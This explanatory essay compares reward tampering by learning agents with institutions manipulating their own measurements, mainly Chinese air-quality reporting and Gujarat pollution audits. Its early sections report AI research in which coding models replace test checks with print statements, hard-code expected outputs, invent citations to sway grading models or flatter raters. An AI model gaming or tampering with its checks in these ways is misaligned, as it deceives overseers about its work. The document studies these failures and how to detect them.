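# Optimizers that influence their own measurement: self-reporting and reward tampering

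## When the measured party controls the measurement

In machine learning, reward tampering occurs when a program that learns from a score gains influence over how that score is produced. It might edit the tests that grade its work or flatter the person who rates it. The score then rises while the work stays the same or gets worse. Institutions have had the same problem for much longer. Schools administer the tests that decide their standing, and police forces count the crimes they solve, so both can improve their figures without teaching better or solving more crimes.

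### Campbell's two laws

The best-known statement of the institutional problem comes from Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on methods for telling whether social programmes succeed. His paper *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979) argues that the more a number influences a society's decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to monitor. People now cite these as a single Campbell's law, but Campbell spoke of two laws, and in practice either effect can occur without the other.

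Campbell's police example shows corruption of both the measure and the process it monitors. American cities judged some police departments by their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Drawing on fieldwork by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell described officers who failed to record citizens' complaints, or recorded them only after solving the crime. This distorted the clearance rate without affecting crime itself. But the clearance rate also affected plea bargaining. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. As a result, the courts gave the lightest sentences to the burglars who confessed to the most crimes.

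Soviet nail factories gamed their targets while reporting their output accurately. When planners set targets by weight, the factories made only the largest nails, and when planners set targets by quantity, only the smallest.

Campbell hedged these claims more than his later readers do. He offered the laws "at least for the U.S. scene" and called his evidence mostly anecdotal. He observed that Chicago took elaborate precautions with its elections and very few with its census, yet people distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census. His explanation was that votes had always decided jobs and money, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. If he was right, the stakes attached to a measurement matter at least as much as the precautions protecting it.

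Suppose a health inspector closes any restaurant whose refrigerator runs too warm, and the staff write the temperature on a sheet twice a day. The restaurant is the measured party, the institution (or learning agent) whose performance someone scores. The sheet is the record, the number or verdict on which consequences depend, whether or not it is true. Because the staff fill in the sheet themselves, this is self-reporting. If the inspector leaves a sealed digital thermometer on the shelf, she has an independent measure, a second measurement of the same thing that the measured party cannot influence, or can influence much less. For example, a cook who cannot change the thermometer's stored readings can still move it to the coldest corner.

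### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes a situation and takes an action. It then receives a reward, which is just a number. The rule that links situations to actions is the agent's policy, and after each batch of experience a training algorithm updates the policy so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. The quantity to maximise is usually a sum of future rewards,

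$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The task itself appears nowhere in this sum. When developers train a coding agent built on a language model, the model is the policy, an action is a piece of text or a command, and the reward might be 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

The standard theory places the computation of reward outside the agent because the reward defines the task, and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. In a real system, this separation is an engineering assumption. The reward comes from a program on a computer, a camera, or a person's judgment, all of which are part of the world the agent acts in.

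Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call this machinery the reward process in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They say it typically includes a reward function written in code, a mechanism that collects data for the function, and sometimes a way for users to revise the function. A sensor or a test records part of what happens in the world, and an evaluator, which may be a person, a model or a program, judges that record. Code turns the judgement into a number, which the training algorithm uses to update the policy. Often the evaluator is a reward model, which developers have trained to predict how people would rate an answer. In that case users' feedback enters earlier, when the reward model is trained, and shapes every later judgement.

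The observed reward is the number that comes out at the end of the chain. The intended reward is the number that would have come out if the whole chain had worked as its designers meant. Training uses only the observed reward.

### Where an agent can reach the score

The last part of the measurement chain is the reward code and the channel that carries its output. Everitt and colleagues point to a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. They call the example "partially real" because the bug exists but the agent is hypothetical.

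*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a coding model write access to the files that evaluated it. The model replaced the checks in the test function with print statements, so the tests would pass whatever the code did. The researchers caution that they designed this testbed to make the behaviour visible, that production systems do not typically grant such access, and that removing the access is easier than most other fixes.

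An agent can also influence an evaluator's verdict through the work it submits. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on making reward models more robust, lists ways a bad answer to a legal question can look good. The answer may contain citations to cases that do not exist, Latin maxims with no substance, or reasoning that arrives at the outcome the user hoped for.

That last method also works on users directly. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and it earns reward whenever their approval feeds into training. An agent might go further and change the users themselves. Everitt and colleagues mention, only as a hypothesis, that social media algorithms influence people's emotional state to generate more "likes".

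| Where the agent acts | With a learning agent | With an institution |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code or channel | Overwriting the function that returns the score | A city office reporting cleaner air than its monitors recorded |
| Test files and sensors | Deleting a failing check, covering a camera | School staff correcting pupils' answer sheets |
| Evaluator | Inventing sources to impress a grading model | A factory choosing and paying its own auditor |
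| Users who give feedback | Flattering the people who rate the answers | A local party coaching residents before a satisfaction survey |

Campbell predicted that once opinion surveys determined the fate of local services, people would campaign to get particular answers from respondents and attempt something comparable to stuffing ballot boxes.

The analogy between the two columns has to be tested against the evidence, and it might fail in some obvious ways. A police captain knows what the clearance rate is for and can weigh promotion against the risk of disgrace, whereas a policy in training may do neither, because the update reinforces whatever came before a high score.

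Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a small experiment to show how little motive may be involved in tampering with a measurement. In its toy problem, a dog decides whether to wear its coat on a walk. A barometer in the house helps to predict the weather, and the dog can press a button that forces the reading to "high" without changing the weather. The reward depends on the real weather. The dog gains 8 points for walking without a coat in sunshine and loses 8 for doing so in rain.

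Ashton hid the true air pressure and trained two standard algorithms ten times each. In all ten of its runs, DQN learned to press the button when the barometer read low and then walk out without a coat, relying on the false reading. A2C always learned to wait for a genuine high reading, and earned about twice the reward (4.15 on average against 2.05). Ashton suspects the cause is DQN's memory of past experience, which mixes genuine high readings with those the button produced.

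This was a mistake about cause and effect. It was not reward tampering, because the reward process stayed intact and the agent lost points by interfering. So an agent's interference with an instrument does not show that the agent benefits, let alone that it interfered in order to benefit.

### Tampering and gaming

Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" to mean improper influence on the reward process. They exclude what they call gaming, which is scoring well on an intact measure without doing the intended task.

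Critics of high-stakes exams have long complained that teachers "teach to the test", drilling whatever the exam covers and dropping the rest. This is gaming, because the pupils really did give the answers that were scored. In Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, the economist Steven Levitt remarks that neither side of the debate had worried about outright cheating, such as staff changing pupils' responses on the answer sheets. Changing the responses is input tampering, because the staff alter what is scored but leave the scoring itself intact.

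Coding agents produce a close parallel. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting such behaviour, gives the example of a program that should sort documents into groups. A model that knows the test inputs can write the expected group numbers straight into its code, which then passes the unchanged tests without grouping anything. In another example, the model has access to both its solution and the file that checks it, and it tampers with the measurement by replacing the check with one that always passes.

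One way to distinguish the two cases is to check whether the designers' account of how the score was produced is still true. It is still true for the hard-coded answers, because the original tests, though poor, ran on the code the model submitted. Editing the file made the account false, because the tests that ran were no longer the ones the designers had written.

It is not always clear whether a case is gaming or tampering. Campbell describes private contractors in Texarkana who were paid according to pupils' gains in test scores and who taught the answers to specific items on the final test. They didn't alter any answer sheets, but if the test was meant to rely on secrecy, they had compromised the measurement before any pupil took it. The contractors argued that the agreed goal was higher scores on that one test. A persuasive but false answer to a human grader is similarly hard to classify.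 It looks like gaming if it only exploits the grader's weak judgement, and more like tampering if it influences the grader in ways that would disqualify a lawyer addressing a jury.

Researchers also draw the line between gaming and tampering in different places. Quan and colleagues classify "test modification" as evaluation gaming and reserve "reward tampering" for changes to the code that computes the reward or verification signal. In coding tasks, the tests are often that code, so reasonable people could classify the same edit differently. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, uses the broader term "reward hacking" for exploiting visible tests, manipulating the environment in which code runs, and even neglecting qualities that nobody measures. A reported rate of reward hacking can therefore include a lot of gaming without any tampering.

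The difference matters for theory too. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat an AI agent and its designer as an exact instance of an economic model from 1991, in which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers shift effort towards whatever is easy to measure. Suppose that good work has $N$ qualities and the evaluation covers only $K$ of them. The designer gives quality $i$ the weight $w_i$, the evaluation gives it $r_i$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the evaluation drives behaviour. The agent then acts as if the weights were

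$$\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if measured}, \qquad (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if unmeasured.}$$

Effort is limited, so the unmeasured qualities get less of it than the designer would choose. This is a result about gaming, because the evaluation stays fixed. Wang and Huang also discuss agents that degrade the evaluation itself. They conjecture, with partial formal analysis, that above some threshold of capability, agents move from a "Goodhart regime" of gaming to a "Campbell regime" of sabotage. Goodhart's law is the economists' maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The "Campbell" label is slightly misleading, because Campbell's nail factories did not tamper with the scales.

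### What the record cannot reveal

An honest restaurant with a cold refrigerator and a dishonest one with a warm refrigerator can both show an inspector a sheet of perfect temperatures. Tampering makes the record look like success, so the inspector cannot tell the two apart from the record alone. Similarly, a rising observed reward is not enough to tell whether a training run involves tampering. Detecting it requires a second measurement that can stand in for the intended reward. Campbell noted that unrecorded complaints were hard to check because no independent record of them existed, and in Texarkana it took an outside evaluator to uncover the coaching.

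Careless tampering sometimes leaves traces in the record. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, Levitt and Brian Jacob used test scores from Chicago pupils in the third to seventh grades to develop a statistical technique for finding classrooms where staff had probably altered the answer sheets. One sign was a suspicious pattern of answers within a class. Their paper *Rotten Apples* estimates that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms a year, and that it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, as Campbell would have predicted. The figure is a minimum because a teacher who altered a few answers at random could well escape detection.

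Investigators studying learning agents often have a transcript of what the agent did, which is better evidence than answer patterns. Quan and colleagues asked language models to read such transcripts and say whether the agent had hacked its reward. In the reward-tampering category, the four stronger models with full coverage were right 98 to 100 percent of the time. Where the agent had interfered with timeouts or other parts of the test environment, they were right only 54 to 72 percent of the time, though on no more than 43 cases. They also did worse, by 11 to 16 percentage points, on two collections of long transcripts in which agents used tools. A transcript is an independent measure only if the agent cannot edit it or sway whoever reads it.

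A gap between the record and a second measurement does not prove tampering, because two instruments can disagree even when nobody has interfered with either. Better evidence comes from a comparison in which control over the measurement changes and little else does. Natural experiments come close to this when a government changes who reports a figure, as happened with air quality in Chinese cities. Randomised experiments do it deliberately, by varying who pays a factory's auditor or who marks an exam. For learning agents, causal theory can identify when an agent would have an incentive to tamper, but not whether any agent does. Laboratory studies give agents access to their own reward signal, tests of coding agents give them access to the checks on their work, and training experiments let people supply the score. There have also been incidents in systems that companies were building or had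 released, where the stakes were real but there was no control group.

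## Natural experiments: Chinese air quality data under three reporting systems

Between 2000 and 2018, three different systems produced China's official air quality figures. At first, city officials collected the readings and reported the results. Then automatic stations began sending readings straight to the central government, although the cities still maintained the equipment. In 2016 private firms took over the maintenance. These reforms changed who controlled the measurement but did not suddenly change the air, so if the figures jump at one of the handovers, somebody had probably been adjusting them. Economists call this a natural experiment because the reforms can be used to test for manipulation even though nobody designed them as research.

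### Blue sky days

China's environment ministry began publishing a daily air pollution index for large cities in June 2000. The index was based on readings of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and PM10 (particles no more than 10 micrometres wide). A formula converted the city's average for each pollutant into a number between 0 and 500, and the highest of the three became that day's index. PM10 usually had the highest number, and a PM10 average of 150 micrograms per cubic metre gave an index of 100.

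A day with an index of 100 or below was officially a "blue sky day". From 2003, a city could win the title of "national environmental protection model city" only if at least 80 percent of the days in a year were blue sky days, and in 2007 the ministry raised this to 85 percent. A day at 100 therefore counted towards a city's target and a day at 101 did not, although the difference in the air was too small to see.

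This was self-reporting, because the offices that supplied the index were both local branches of the ministry and part of the city government. The ministry had no practical way to verify each day's figure. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, looked for signs of manipulation in 126,688 daily reports from 37 large cities between June 2000 and October 2009. With honest reporting, the number of days should change gradually from one index value to the next. Instead, there were 1,367 days at 99 and 1,005 at 100, but only 509 at 101.

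To test this formally, they fitted separate smooth curves to the counts below and above 100 and compared the curves' heights at the cutoff. They also had to rule out the formula as the cause, because it changes at the boundaries between air quality categories. So for days when PM10 had set the index, they calculated the PM10 concentration from the index and looked for a break at 150 micrograms. The table converts their estimates into percentages, giving the height of the curve just above the cutoff as a share of the height just below. Without a break, the figure would be 100 percent.

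| Days included | Index, cutoff at 100 | PM10, cutoff at 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | 66% | 60% |
| 2003–2006 | 38% | 50% |
| 2007–2009 | 41% | 52% |
| Model cities, from the year before the award | 21% | 43% |
| All other days | 59% | 58% |

The break grew after 2003 and was largest in the model cities, as one would expect if the award encouraged manipulation. But the break already existed before 2003, and it grew much less in the PM10 figures, so the award cannot have been the only reason for it. Newspapers also reported the annual count of blue sky days, and local governments announced it as a goal at the start of the year and an achievement at the end.

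A more innocent explanation would be that a city closed a few factories whenever the index was heading for 103 but did nothing when it was heading for 300. That would be gaming in the sense used here, because the index would still be accurate. Chen and colleagues doubt that any city could do this precisely enough, because weather accounts for 40 percent of the variation in PM10, by one estimate they cite, and the index averages readings from several stations over a whole day.

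They also checked satellite measurements of aerosol optical depth, which is how much sunlight the particles in a column of air absorb or scatter. These data had no break, though they might have had one if cities had really been cleaning the air on borderline days. Weather observers' estimates of visibility did have large breaks, but these were at multiples of five kilometres, because people round, and nobody gained anything from them. A break at a threshold is therefore good evidence of manipulation only if the threshold matters to whoever reports the number.

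The timing of the reports gives better evidence about motive. For each city, Chen and colleagues calculated how much pressure it was under on 30 September:

$$\text{pressure} = \frac{\text{blue sky days required} - \text{blue sky days so far}}{\text{days left in the year}}$$

A city's pressure was 1 if it needed every remaining day to count toward its target, and 0 if it had already met the target. In the last three months of the year a city won the award, moving from a pressure of 0.1 to 0.6 was associated with a 6.2 percentage point higher chance that PM10 would fall just below the cutoff, and a 3.0 point lower chance that it would fall just above. These effects are large, since only 5.9 and 2.3 percent of days were in those two ranges to begin with.

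The link with year-end pressure disappeared once a city had the title, which the ministry has never revoked as far as Chen and colleagues know. But the break at 100 stayed as large as before, so officials apparently had other reasons to stay below 100.

The index was still informative, since it rose and fell with visibility and with the satellite data. These correlations were no weaker near 100. Chen and colleagues had expected them to be weaker there if officials were inventing numbers just under the cutoff. But they point out that the correlations would survive if officials subtracted five points, reporting 105 as 100 and 104 as 99.

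Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang also found an irregular distribution at 100, in *Effortless Perfection* (2014). But *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers cannot use a threshold test to tell whether officials manipulated only the days near the threshold. If a city cut every reading by a third, the distribution would still be smooth. To detect that kind of manipulation, researchers needed a time when officials lost control of all the readings at once.

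### The day the stations went automatic

In 2008 the United States embassy in Beijing began tweeting hourly readings of fine particles, which were typically higher than the official figures. Anyone could look up these independent readings, and they made people doubt the official ones. This distrust helped lead the government to revise its air quality standards in 2012 and build a national network of stations that sent their readings to the central government in real time.

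Before this, local bureaus had submitted data that nobody validated. They could leave out the most polluted hours or write down a lower number. In the new network, a large difference between neighbouring stations triggered an alert. The ministry added instruments for other pollutants, but according to Greenstone and colleagues, the equipment and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same. A new instrument could have produced higher readings even if reporting had not changed.

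Cities joined the network in waves, with deadlines of 1 January 2013 for one group and 1 January 2014 for another. Greenstone and colleagues found the exact date for 123 cities, which had 654 stations with data from both before and after. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares outcomes just before and just after a cutoff on the assumption that everything except the treatment changes gradually. Here the cutoff was a date. If $P$ is reported PM10 and $d$ is the number of days since automation, the jump is

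$$\beta = \lim_{d \downarrow 0} E[P \mid d] \; - \; \lim_{d \uparrow 0} E[P \mid d].$$

The researchers fitted a line to the readings on each side of the date a station switched reporting systems, giving more weight to days close to it, and measured the gap between the two lines on that date. All the stations in a city made the switch on the same day, but each had its own before-and-after series, so the researchers describe this as 654 designs rather than one.

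After automation, reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which is 35 percent of the post-automation average and a larger percentage of the lower figures cities had reported before. At one station in Zhuzhou, readings had averaged around 11 micrograms with very little variation. After automation, they were several times higher and changed from day to day, as real pollution levels do. Readings at one Beijing station hardly changed.

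A jump could also mean that the air really got worse, because the deadlines fell in winter, when Chinese air is dirtiest. To account for this, Greenstone and colleagues adjusted for the weather and the month. They also compared stations that joined in January 2013 with the nearest stations that joined a year later, which went through the same winter. Reported PM10 stayed higher at the stations that joined first for the rest of the year.

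The satellite series is the best answer. Aerosol optical depth did not change detectably at the date of automation. The estimated change was −0.005, against an average of about 0.56, and the margin of error excludes a change of more than about 8 percent in either direction. Monthly data could miss a few bad days, but the increase in reported PM10 lasted for months.

Some cities joined before their deadline, and a city that had been understating its pollution might have chosen a season when pollution was falling, so that the jump was harder to notice. In the 84 cities that waited for the deadline, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms. PM10 determined the official index more than 90 percent of the time, so officials had little to gain from understating other pollutants. Consistent with this motive, nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent and sulphur dioxide had no clear jump.

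Greenstone and colleagues then estimated the jump separately for the 74 cities with nearly complete data. It was positive and statistically significant in 33 of them. If every city had reported honestly, about two would have shown such a jump by chance. In 12 cities the estimated jump was more than 75 micrograms.

The cities that under-reported most were poorer and had dirtier air. A city was 18 percentage points more likely to be among the 33 if its reconstructed true PM10 before automation was one standard deviation higher. An index of local corruption, based on convictions of officials, had no clear relationship with under-reporting. Manipulation may have depended more on how far a city was from its targets than on whether its officials were unusually dishonest, but these are correlations across a small number of cities.

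The false figures probably affected the public's behaviour. Online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled just after automation, and the increase was larger in the cities that had been under-reporting. Greenstone and colleagues caution that the government was also publicising air pollution at the time, so people may have been reacting to the publicity rather than to the corrected numbers.

### Water and gauze

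After automation, officials could no longer record the readings themselves, but city bureaus still operated and maintained the stations. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) cites ministry reports that officials commonly sprayed water near the sensors, which settles the dust and lowers the reading. The paper includes a photograph of a mist cannon spraying above a station.

In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the air samplers. They sometimes removed it when the readings became implausibly low, then put it back when pollution rose. According to a press account, they could follow their district's ranking on an app. This is input tampering, because the ministry received accurate records of the sensors' measurements, but the air had been filtered before it reached the sensors.

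Spraying water near a monitor is much harder to detect from the data than a falsified number. An official with a water cannon can lower a reading but can't control whether it lands at 99 or 101, so there is no reason to expect a break at the threshold. Greenstone and colleagues found no bunching at the cutoffs after automation and took this as further evidence that the data had improved. It is good evidence that officials had stopped choosing numbers, but only weak evidence that they had stopped spraying.

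It is unclear how common sensor tampering was. The evidence comes from ministry reports and press stories, and regulators told Greenstone and colleagues that the typical methods were selective reporting and plain misreporting. If cities began tampering with their sensors as soon as the stations were automated, they had previously been hiding more pollution than the 35 percent jump suggests.

### Firms with something to sell

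The ministry then removed the stations from city control. In October 2015 it announced a national tender that divided the country into twelve lots. Six firms won two lots each, with contracts for 2016 to 2018. Most provinces contained two lots, and no firm could run both.

The ministry tried to keep cities from influencing the firms that monitored their air. Each firm's territory was scattered across distant provinces, which made close ties with local officials less likely, and no firm ran stations in its home city. The ministry also covered the operating costs, which avoided the conflict of interest that arises when a client pays its own auditor. But all six firms were major suppliers of monitoring equipment, and cities could still buy other things from them. Cities regularly needed equipment and services for additional stations in outlying districts and industrial zones.

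Fisman and colleagues collected 431 contracts that local environmental bureaus signed with the six firms between 2015 and 2018. For each city, they compared its dealings with its own monitor to its dealings with the other five firms, before and after the reform. If $Y$ is the share of city-firm pairs that signed a contract in a given quarter, the quantity of interest is

$$(Y^{\text{own}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{own}}_{\text{before}}) - (Y^{\text{other}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{other}}_{\text{before}}).$$

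Anything that made cities buy more monitoring equipment in general drops out, because it would have raised sales for all six firms.

In 2015 the average pair had a 12.5 percent chance of signing a contract in a given quarter. After the reform, the chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for a city's own monitor than for the other firms. The increase came abruptly in 2016, with no sign of a trend beforehand.

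These figures cover only pairs that signed at least one contract during the four years. Across all 1,926 possible pairs, the chance more than doubled but stayed very low, rising 1.2 percentage points from 0.9 percent. Only 34 of the 291 cities in the paper's comparison bought anything from their own monitor in 2016 to 2018, so what happened in those cities does not describe Chinese cities in general.

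The ministry assigned firms by scoring their bids rather than by lottery, so a firm could in principle have won the lots where it already had friends. Fisman and colleagues found that earlier contracts, distance and a shared province did not predict which firm a city got. That is reassuring, though these three variables cannot capture everything that matters in a business relationship.

Fisman and colleagues cannot rule out that cities may have awarded the contracts because they had got to know the firm already working for them. They argue that familiarity would have grown slowly, whereas the contracts came at once, and that familiarity should have mattered most for firms based far away, which it did not. They admit that neither argument is decisive.

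The difference between cities with younger and older leaders is harder to explain away. Most promotions of city leaders happen around the National People's Congress, which met in March 2018. Officials retire at 60 and must be able to serve three more years when they take a new post, so a Communist Party secretary, the top official in a city, had little hope of promotion if he was 58 or older at the time of the congress. After the reform, contracts with the city's own monitor rose sharply where the secretary was 57 or younger, but there was no significant rise where he was older.

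This clean split depends on leaving out Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing. With those four included, the older group also has a significant increase, though smaller than the younger group's. The exclusion is reasonable because party secretaries there retire at 65, so the cutoff at 57 means little for them.

### What the contracts bought

After a city signed its first contract with its monitor, the stations reported about 5 percent less PM2.5 (particles up to 2.5 micrometres wide) and about 4 percent less PM10. The satellite estimate of PM2.5 around the same stations changed by 0.1 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 3 percent either way, so a small real improvement is possible. But the station readings fell by about 5 percent relative to the satellite estimate, a statistically significant difference.

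Cities chose when to sign these contracts, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from automation, where the government imposed a deadline. A city might have rewarded a firm that already reported low figures, or a firm might have kept its readings high until the city bought something. In either case the readings should have moved before the contract, and they did not. Fisman and colleagues add that a private firm would hardly dare to extort a Chinese city government, which could report it to Beijing.

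The study has no document in which a firm promises lower readings in return for business. It infers an unspoken exchange from averages over many cities, which cannot show that any particular city took part. It also lacks the exact dates when stations changed hands in 2016. Excluding that year made the estimated fall in PM2.5 larger, but the fall in PM10 was no longer statistically significant.

Rain normally lowers readings by washing particles out of the air. In cities that had signed a contract with their monitor, however, wetter periods barely lowered reported PM2.5. The evidence is indirect, but one explanation is that someone was already spraying water on the dry days, leaving fewer particles for the rain to remove. If so, this old method continued after the change of operator.

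The contracts also seem to have changed how cities treated polluters. Fisman and colleagues compared air pollution penalties at plants within 15 kilometres of a station with those at plants 30 to 45 kilometres away, whose smoke was unlikely to affect the readings. Before a city signed, about 2.9 percent of plants received such a penalty each quarter. After it signed, the rate for nearby plants fell by 2.2 percentage points relative to the rate for distant ones.

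More than half of that relative fall came from a 1.3-point increase at the distant plants, and the drop near the stations was just under one point. Penalties for water, noise and soil pollution did not change. The plants near the stations were about twice as large and emitted more, so inspectors seem to have turned from large polluters to small ones. Campbell had predicted this second kind of damage, in which a measure corrupts the process it was supposed to monitor.

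Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid 65 to 130 percent of the improvement from outsourcing in cities that signed contracts with their monitors. This is the paper's most striking figure and its least secure. They started with the more polluted half of cities and compared satellite readings from the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. By 2018, PM2.5 in cities with such contracts was about 0.56 micrograms per cubic metre higher than the trend in other cities would imply. They divided this difference by the improvement that a different study had credited to real-time monitoring, 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms.

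The denominator therefore comes from an earlier programme, and nobody has measured the benefit of outsourcing itself. In the less polluted half of cities, the difference had the opposite sign and was far from significant. The paper calls the ratio a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it supports little more than the claim that the harm to real air quality may have been as large as the gains from a typical monitoring reform.

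### How good a benchmark is a satellite?

All three studies use satellite data as the independent measure, which city officials could not tamper with. But satellites measure optical depth through the whole column of air above a place, not just the air people breathe. Optical depth is available only when the sky is fairly clear, and it responds more to fine particles than to coarse ones. Chen and colleagues had usable satellite data for only half of the days in their sample.

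Fisman and colleagues' main satellite series combines satellite data with a model of the atmosphere, on a grid with cells about 50 kilometres across. They interpolated it to estimate values for the 10 kilometres around each station. At that resolution, a city that cleaned the air in the few streets around its monitors would look the same as a city that sprayed the sensor.

A more accurate benchmark may be less independent of the station readings it is used to check. One alternative series matches those readings almost perfectly, partly because its makers calibrated it against ground stations. Fisman and colleagues rejected another, more detailed series because it used the stations' own reports as an input. If officials bias the ground readings, some of that bias can enter the series meant to expose it.

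To address this, they repeated the analysis with several satellite series, including raw optical depth within 5 kilometres of the stations, and none dropped when the contracts began. This is persuasive about the timing but less so about the exact size of the manipulation, because the satellite estimates do not move one for one with the stations' reports.

### Number, sensor, monitor

City officials altered air quality figures when they recorded the figures themselves. After stations began transmitting data automatically, some officials tampered with the sensors, and after private firms took charge of the sensors, some cities gave those firms business. These steps overlap, as the rain results suggest. The evidence is strong for altered figures, mostly anecdotal for sensor tampering, and statistical but indirect for influence over the firms.

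The detectable manipulation also became smaller. Reported PM10 had risen by 35 percent on average when cities lost control of the number, whereas a contract with the monitor lowered it by about 4 percent, in about one city in nine. The one-in-nine figure counts only manipulation that began with a contract, so it excludes any city that kept spraying its sensors without buying one.

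## Experiments on who does the grading: factory auditors and exam markers

China's environment ministry chose and paid the firms that ran its air monitors, but some cities apparently won influence over those firms by giving them other business. Factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had more direct influence over their pollution auditors, because each factory hired and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants. The Chinese cities had chosen whether to sign contracts, but the researchers in Gujarat picked the plants at random, so the two groups differed only by chance before the trial began.

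### An auditor the plant could replace

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. An audit team visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons. It was supposed to sample the waste water and chimney gases. It then sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

On paper, the scheme required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and allowed a firm that filed false reports to lose its certificate. But a plant that disliked its readings could hire another firm next time, so a reputation for leniency helped firms win work. Because the plant chose and paid whoever wrote its record, the arrangement was in practice close to self-reporting.

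Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit. Most plants in the trial made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors must have been skipping some of the measurements.

### Four changes at once

The new rules applied to 233 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for the 2009 and 2010 audits, while 240 plants kept the old ones. Under the new rules, a plant had to accept an auditor the researchers chose at random from the firms that volunteered. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees regardless of what the auditor reported, which was enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.

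The researchers also arranged repeat measurements, which they called backchecks, for a random fifth of the auditors' readings. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the original reading, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors knew that backchecks could happen but not where.

In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings agreed with the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

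Late in the second year, the colleges also revisited some of the plants that were still under the old rules. They gave the auditors no warning and did not pass the results to the regulator. This gave the researchers an independent measure for both groups.

### What the second measurement found

The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit, including 73 percent with readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit. In the backchecks, 19 percent of plants were in that range and 59 percent were over the limit.

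The backchecks showed that the plants' actual emissions did not bunch below the limit, so the bunching in the auditors' reports cannot be explained mainly by plants spending just enough on filters to pass. The backchecks also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking a sample, even where a sample would have made the plant look better.

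Plants knew in advance when the auditor would visit, but not when the colleges would. Some may have run their pollution controls only for the audit, which would make an honest audit reading look false beside the backcheck. This could explain part of the gap, but hardly why so many readings fell in one narrow band. Nor does it easily explain the difference between the two groups, because both scheduled their audits in advance.

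Across eight air and water pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did in their backchecks. Under the new rules the gap was about 5 points, or 81 percent smaller. The 29-point figure may not be exact for all plants under the old rules, because the colleges did not revisit a purely random sample of them. The researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the new rules.

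Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors still placed 39 percent of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the backchecks.

Around six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction came from cleaner waste water, and the estimate for air was small and not statistically significant. The size of the reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they believe the high readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

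The plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest ones, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain why. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 percent of cases, compared with under 10 percent for plants less than 50 percent over. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an accurate audit.

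### Which change did the work?

The trial cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. Testing each part separately would have required many more plants. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay without checks would let auditors pocket the money, and checks alone would leave them wanting to please the plants that might rehire them. Even a randomly assigned auditor would have reason to skip the sampling if the fee did not cover it. This argument is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

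In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firm reported compliance less often at the plants under the new rules. More honest firms joining the trial cannot explain this difference. A general increase in a firm's income or an awareness of being studied cannot explain it either, since both should have affected all the firm's reports. However, when this comparison uses the backchecks to allow for actual pollution, the estimated effect is smaller and no longer statistically significant.

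Bonuses for accuracy began a year after the other new rules, which provides some separate evidence of their effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling during 2009, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. At the other plants it stayed roughly flat. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, and they had also shown each auditor how accurate its first-year readings were to explain the bonus, so some auditors may have responded to seeing their scores.

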